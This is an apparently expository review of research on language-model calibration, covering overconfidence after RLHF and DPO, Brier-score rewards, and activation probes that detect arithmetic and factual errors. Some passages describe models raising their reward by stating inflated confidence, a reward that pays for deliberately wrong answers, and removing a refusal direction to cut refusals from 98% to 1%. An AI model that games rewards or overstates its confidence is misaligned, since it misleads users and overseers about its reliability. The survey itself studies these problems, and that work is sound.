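A pass-or-fail reward instead favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions averages a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always gives the first answer averages 0.60. Training thus pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. DPO also concentrates probability, because widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers lowers its loss, regardless of how often answers like the chosen one are right.

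Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. The base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated than the version tuned with both, which was clearly overconfident. SFT can also harm calibration. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but that loss encourages calibration only on text like the training examples. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after SFT alone. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct token slightly below 100%, reduced this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

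Reward models also introduce a bias toward stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. A model trained on such rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence.

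### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence can nevertheless be more useful than token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested tuned models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of mostly factual questions. The confidence scores the models gave when asked were typically better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, and often halved the ECE.

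When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each of the four MMLU options in turn, the stated confidence of all six tuned models was less well calibrated than that of their base versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.41. This finding and that of Tian and colleagues can both be true, because Tian and colleagues compared two signals within the same tuned models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same signal before and after tuning.

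The tuned models also stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. Moving the same answer to the user's turn lowered the stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points and the ECE by 0.18. This remedy is easy to apply, but the test overstates its benefit. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option improves the score, even if it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

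On word problems, a model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before RLHF, the Llama 3 8B model tested by Leng and colleagues solved 54.8% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps, with an ECE of 0.44. After RLHF, it solved 73.9%, with an ECE of 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost 100% both times, which implies that the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer. The ECE fell only because more of the answers were right. AUROC was 0.51 before RLHF and 0.52 after, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

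The same pattern makes the paper's main comparison weaker than Leng and colleagues describe. They write that RLHF worsened calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons for this model. Their reward-model experiment is better evidence for the bias than these scores are.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Leng and colleagues tried to remove the bias by retraining the reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On SciQ, a science question set, this cut the RLHF-trained model's ECE from 0.068 to 0.027. But AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.61, so the confidence scores matched accuracy more closely but were slightly less useful for identifying errors.

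Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put calibration into the reward itself. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

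p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

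Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that stated its confidence accurately would average −0.24 on that answer, but it could get a perfect 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty can create the same incentive to give wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer certain to be wrong.

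The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from supplied documents. The researchers had removed some of these documents. The other set used 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training and signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
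| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained without it was not taught to state its confidence, but this is not the main reason for the difference, because prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

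HotpotQA does not test recall, because its prompts include the documents. Damani and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA models on six other benchmarks, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA without documents. The average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward, and 0.21 when a Brier term was added to that reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

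Researchers have since varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops stated confidence and trains the model so that its samples agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong.

### Damage to calibration or to ranking

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed an early RLHF model's calibration on three different tests. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities. With two options, this setting turns a probability of 99% into about 86% and one of 90% into about 71%. The model becomes less confident but still ranks its answers in the same order. RLHF therefore seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without removing the information it gives about which answers are likely to be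 right. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot repair.

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that whether a tuned model's confidence reveals its errors depends on the task and on how confidence is measured. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness always reported full confidence, but the probability it assigned to its answer still had the best AUROC in their table, 0.72. On mathematics, answer probability was barely better than chance. A model's reasoning has usually settled the result of a mathematics problem before it writes the final answer, so it can copy a wrong number with as high a probability as a right one. A separate model trained to judge the written solutions reached an AUROC of 0.78, so the solutions still contained signs of error.

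The base model's stated confidence barely ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on mathematics, so tuning could remove little of that ability. Agreement among sampled answers may be more vulnerable. If tuning makes a model repeat the same answer 50 times whether it is right or wrong, agreement no longer distinguishes the two cases, and a user who sees only the text cannot recover the difference by rescaling the agreement scores.

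A model's confidence can also still rank its answers well when something other than preference tuning has made it poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model, using only trivia, to predict whether it could answer a question. On arithmetic, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.93 but a poor Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved the Brier score to 0.042 and the AUROC to 0.99. After training on trivia alone, the model's confidence was already generally higher for sums it would get right than for those it would get wrong, but the confidence levels did not match its actual accuracy on arithmetic.

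There is therefore strong evidence that tuning damages calibration, but limited and mixed evidence that it damages ranking. A developer who has the model's probabilities and some checked answers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the probabilities.

### Newer commercial models

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) measured the confidence of commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy, gives the Brier score a model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its average accuracy.

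| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did much better than they would have with constant confidence, so their confidence must distinguish many right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence also contained some information, but its poor calibration cancelled the benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had similar accuracy, but 4.6 had half the ECE. Tuned models can therefore be fairly well calibrated, although a human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. More reasoning did not reliably improve calibration. GPT-5's ECE was 0.078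 at its low reasoning setting, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high.

Calibration remains harder for long factual answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) measured stated confidence in biographies. For individual claims, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For whole sentences, it rose to 0.28 and 0.48. This may be because a sentence often combines several claims. If a sentence makes three independent claims that are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

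## Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

A tuned model can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, but its activations may differ between the two. Researchers look for such differences with probes, the small classifiers that Allen-Zhu and Li used to find stored biographies and Gekhman and colleagues used to measure hidden knowledge. A developer could run a probe alongside a model to flag doubtful answers. Users of commercial models cannot do this because they have no access to the activations.

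### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for wrong sums, a researcher has the model answer several hundred sums, saves its activations at one token and one layer, and labels each answer right or wrong. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of saved activations and σ, as before, gives a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until wrong answers get high values and right answers get low ones, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on answers that were not in its training set, and usually repeats the process for every layer.

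A probe can score well on a test even if the activations contain no signal of error. It may only detect that a question is hard or, if it is powerful, compute the correct answer from the question. To rule out these explanations, researchers can compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, or test the probe in early layers, where the activations represent the question but not yet the answer.

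### Wrong digits in short sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested the tuned 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit per token, so it has to produce the hundreds digit straight after the equals sign. The researchers trained probes on the activations at that sign. All but one of the model's 3,329 errors on about 320,000 sums had a wrong hundreds digit, so the probes predicted only that digit.

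One of the probes matches the circular number representations described earlier. It projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, as on a clock with ten hours:

digit = angle × 10 / 2π

In the last few layers, this probe predicted with about 92% accuracy which digit the model was about to write. It did as well as an MLP probe with many more parameters. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed in every layer.

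Other probes, trained to predict the correct digit instead of the model's output, were also over 90% accurate. The model got about half of the test sums wrong, so a probe that only reproduced the model's answer would have scored about 50%. To reach 90%, a probe has to predict the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

The probes might have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these probes were 88 to 100% accurate. A probe that could add should therefore have predicted the sum at layer 5, but the probes predicted it reliably only in much later layers. So the probes are unlikely to have done the addition, although the later layers might represent the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. The researchers conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information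 about the correct result, which the probes refine.

They then built error detectors. One type flags an error when the probe for the model's digit and the probe for the correct digit disagree, and another learns directly from answers labelled right or wrong. Most detectors were over 90% accurate and the best reached about 95%. Results were similar for subtraction, for numbers with up to five digits and for another small model, Phi-3.

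These figures come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model normally gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on both kinds of answer. In 10,000 sums, it would flag 99 of the 104 wrong answers but also about 495 of the 9,896 right ones, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong. Such a detector is more useful for choosing which sums to recalculate than for rejecting answers.

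### From single sums to written steps

Sun and colleagues also tested the detectors on word problems from GSM8K that need only addition. They replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and told the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. When the model could write its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

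To see whether the detectors could help correct errors, the researchers ran one on 685 steps. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and changed none of the right steps. When told that it was definitely wrong, the model corrected fewer errors and changed one right step to a wrong one.

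The set contained roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so the detector must have missed nearly half of the errors, perhaps because it had learned to check only the hundreds digit. Even when the detector found an error, the model usually repeated it.

### Carries close to a threshold

*The Shape of Addition* explains how a model's activations can contain the correct digit when it writes a wrong one. The explanation is based mainly on Qwen3 4B adding three ten-digit numbers. For each column, the researchers calculate a "carry potential" from the columns to its right:

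Φ = r₁ / 10 + r₂ / 100 + r₃ / 1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down to a whole number gives the correct carry. The researchers propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds its estimate down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the chance of a wrong carry is

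P(error) = Q(d / s) + Q((1 − d) / s)

where d is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The two terms cover estimates that fall below the lower whole number and estimates that reach the next one.

In the sum 4,738 + 2,964, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units to 12, so Φ for the carry into the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the correct carry is 1. With s = 0.05, the value the researchers found for Qwen3 4B, the model would lose this carry about 34% of the time and write 7,602 instead of 7,702. An error in the carry into the thousands column is very unlikely because Φ is 1.702, which is much further from a whole number. The real risk in such a short sum is probably lower, because the noise level comes from much longer sums.

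As predicted, Qwen3 4B's errors were most common when Φ was near a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The estimated noise rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, which fits the finding by Baeumel and colleagues that sums of many numbers are harder. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, though the formula fitted them slightly less well.

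The researchers also changed the activations directly. Shifting them toward a higher carry made the model write the next higher digit. A small shift corrected two errors close to the threshold, while two correct answers further from it took a larger shift to change. These four examples are limited evidence that the model uses this quantity to choose the digit.

On this account, no separate signal marks an error. The only sign of a wrong answer is that the model's estimate of Φ is close to a whole number, which is also true of some right answers. Consistent with this, the probes predicted the ones digit of the column sum before the carry was added with 98.6% accuracy and the correct incoming carry with 96.8%, but predicted whether the model's digit was right with only 82.4%.

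The researchers used two such probes to correct errors. One reads the column sum and the other estimates Φ, and a program replaces the model's digit if it doesn't fit both values. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. In a stricter version of the program, supplying the true carry raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model's estimate of the carry is therefore the main source of error.

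Sun and colleagues' method of asking the model to try again worked badly on these longer sums. In Gemma 3 4B, it corrected 17.6% of the wrong digits but made 8.7% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy fell slightly because far more digits were right to begin with. In Qwen3 4B, it corrected almost none of the wrong digits.

### Errors in longer solutions

A solution to a competition problem may fail in many ways, not just through a wrong digit at a known place. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict whether a written solution would reach the right answer. They used activations from the end of solutions to 100 problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The probes for four other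 models they tested this way had lower AUROCs, from 0.72 to 0.85.

The researchers write that a signal of error is present from the first step of the solution. Using only that step, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.79, while a classifier trained on the words in the same step scored 0.59. But that classifier used only word frequencies, so the text may contain signs of error that it missed. Damani and colleagues' separate model could often recognise wrong solutions from the full text. It is also unclear how the first step compares with the full solution, because the score for the full solution is about 0.95 in one table and 0.80 in another with fewer problems.

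To check whether the probes detected only how hard a problem was, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5 3B, the average predicted chance of error was 48% for wrong attempts and 28% for right ones, so the probe detected more than difficulty. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5 14B, at 50% and 45%. A Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant difference, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. For that model, the probe's AUROC of 0.85 may largely reflect how hard the problems were.

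Detecting likely errors did little to help correct them. When Qwen2.5 3B made 12 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 88% of the problems. Choosing an attempt at random gave 56% accuracy, choosing the one with the lowest predicted chance of error gave 62%, and choosing the most common answer gave 75%. Shifting the activations away from the direction the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Copying activations from a right attempt into a wrong one mostly lowered accuracy, in one case to zero.

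The probes in *The Shape of Addition* decode the column sum and the carry, from which a program can calculate the correct digit. This made them more useful than probes that only estimate the chance of error, which don't provide a replacement for a wrong answer.

### Signals of false facts

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that, for factual questions, probes detect errors best when they read the activations at the tokens of the answer itself, such as the name of a city, rather than at the words around it. Probes trained on one task often worked poorly on another, so the models do not seem to have a single general signal for errors.

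Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are more active during false answers. They asked six tuned models TriviaQA questions ten times each and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, which left fewer than one neuron in a thousand with a nonzero weight.

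The table shows how often the probe classified new answers correctly. The test sets contained equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
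| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 67.2% | 74.3% | 96.7% |

On Natural Questions, the probe's accuracy was 63 to 72%, so it misclassified about a third of the answers, although Gao and colleagues describe its results as robust. The selected neurons don't fully account for the best results, which were on invented things. For Mistral 7B, a probe using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 81% accuracy on these.

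The researchers also made the selected neurons more or less active while the models answered. Greater activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, give in to a user who disagreed or help with a harmful request. The neurons therefore seem to promote compliance with the user in general, and false answers are one result. Making the neurons less active reduced these behaviours, but the researchers concluded that this remedy was too crude because it is hard to apply without making the model less useful.

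All these tests used short answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the same signals could locate individual false claims in longer text, where a single score for the whole answer is of little use.

### Known and unknown names

A model could avoid many false answers if it recognised when it knew nothing about the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of such recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

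Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. For example, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then changed these features in the tuned 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. When they altered the model's parameters so it could no longer use this feature, it declined far fewer than before. Increasing the known-name feature also reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the known-name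 feature was increased. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall by reducing later layers' attention to the name. According to Geva and colleagues, a model extracts the requested fact at this attention step.

Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known names suppress this refusal. If those features activate for a name about which the model has stored few facts, it makes up an answer. The mechanism is therefore likely to fail for people and things that appear only occasionally in the training data, because the model may recognise their names without having stored the requested fact.

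### Internal signals before and after tuning

Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on base models, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the tuned versions. The base models could therefore already distinguish known from unknown names, and tuning apparently taught them to decline questions about unknown ones. Tuned models that answer every question may also have this signal but not have learned to use it.

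Error signals also seem to exist before tuning. Gao and colleagues trained probes on six tuned models, then applied them to the matching base models without retraining. The probes still distinguished true from false answers much better than chance in all six, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. In most of the models, tuning had also changed the parameters of the selected neurons less than those of other neurons. These results don't show whether the signal is equally strong after tuning, because the researchers did not train a separate probe on each base model for comparison.

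In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of the base, SFT-only and fully tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to label short statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" as true or false.

Du and colleagues used a form of causal tracing in which they copied activations from a true statement into a false one and recorded where this made the model more likely to answer "true". On all seven sets of statements, the pattern for Llama's base version correlated at 0.98 or higher with the patterns for its tuned versions. Correlations were almost as high for Mistral, except in one case where the SFT version labelled most false statements as true. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning does not move stored facts. However, the correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because they set all effects in the lower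 half of the range to zero before comparing them. Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing is also poor evidence about which parameters store a fact.

Activations from the base models almost always worked when the researchers copied them into the tuned models, but the reverse often failed. Tuning therefore seems to keep the existing representations of facts and add new ones.

They next compared "truthfulness directions". For a given layer, this direction is

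t = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements)

A probe can classify a new statement by how far the model's activations for it point in this direction. The table shows how accurately two probes classified statements from the activations of the fully tuned Llama model. One probe used the tuned model's direction and the other used the base model's. For each row, the researchers calculated both directions from the other five kinds of statement.

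| Statements about | Direction from the tuned model | Direction from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Countries of inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Science in general | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own. It was also about as effective at changing the tuned model's answers. Adding it to the tuned model's activations changed "false" to "true", and subtracting it changed "true" to "false". Results for Mistral were similar.

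These probes transferred well between topics, unlike the detectors in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, but their task was easier. They only had to classify simple statements in the prompt, whereas a detector of false answers has to assess what the model has just written, often about a fact the model cannot recall. So a stable truthfulness direction does not guarantee that a tuned model's own errors remain as easy to detect.

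Tuning did change how the model internally represents refusals of harmful requests. Removing the tuned Llama model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Admissions of ignorance are different from these refusals, and Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that such admissions rely more on signals from pretraining.

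Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the overconfidence described in the previous section. They examined entropy neurons, which make all of a model's token probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order, much as the temperature setting does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar parameters, so the researchers concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they did not compare the neurons' activity, which can change with the input even when the parameters stay the same. The internal cause of the overconfidence remains unknown.

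Evidence on arithmetic is weaker still. Du and colleagues included statements such as "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three" but no sums. The studies of wrong digits, carries and written solutions did not compare base models with their tuned versions, and most of the models they tested were small. Both base models such as GPT-J and the tuned Gemma 2 represent digits on circles, so tuning probably preserves the way models represent numbers. It is unclear whether tuning makes wrong sums easier or harder to detect. Researchers could test this by training the same error detectors on a base model and on each of its tuned checkpoints.
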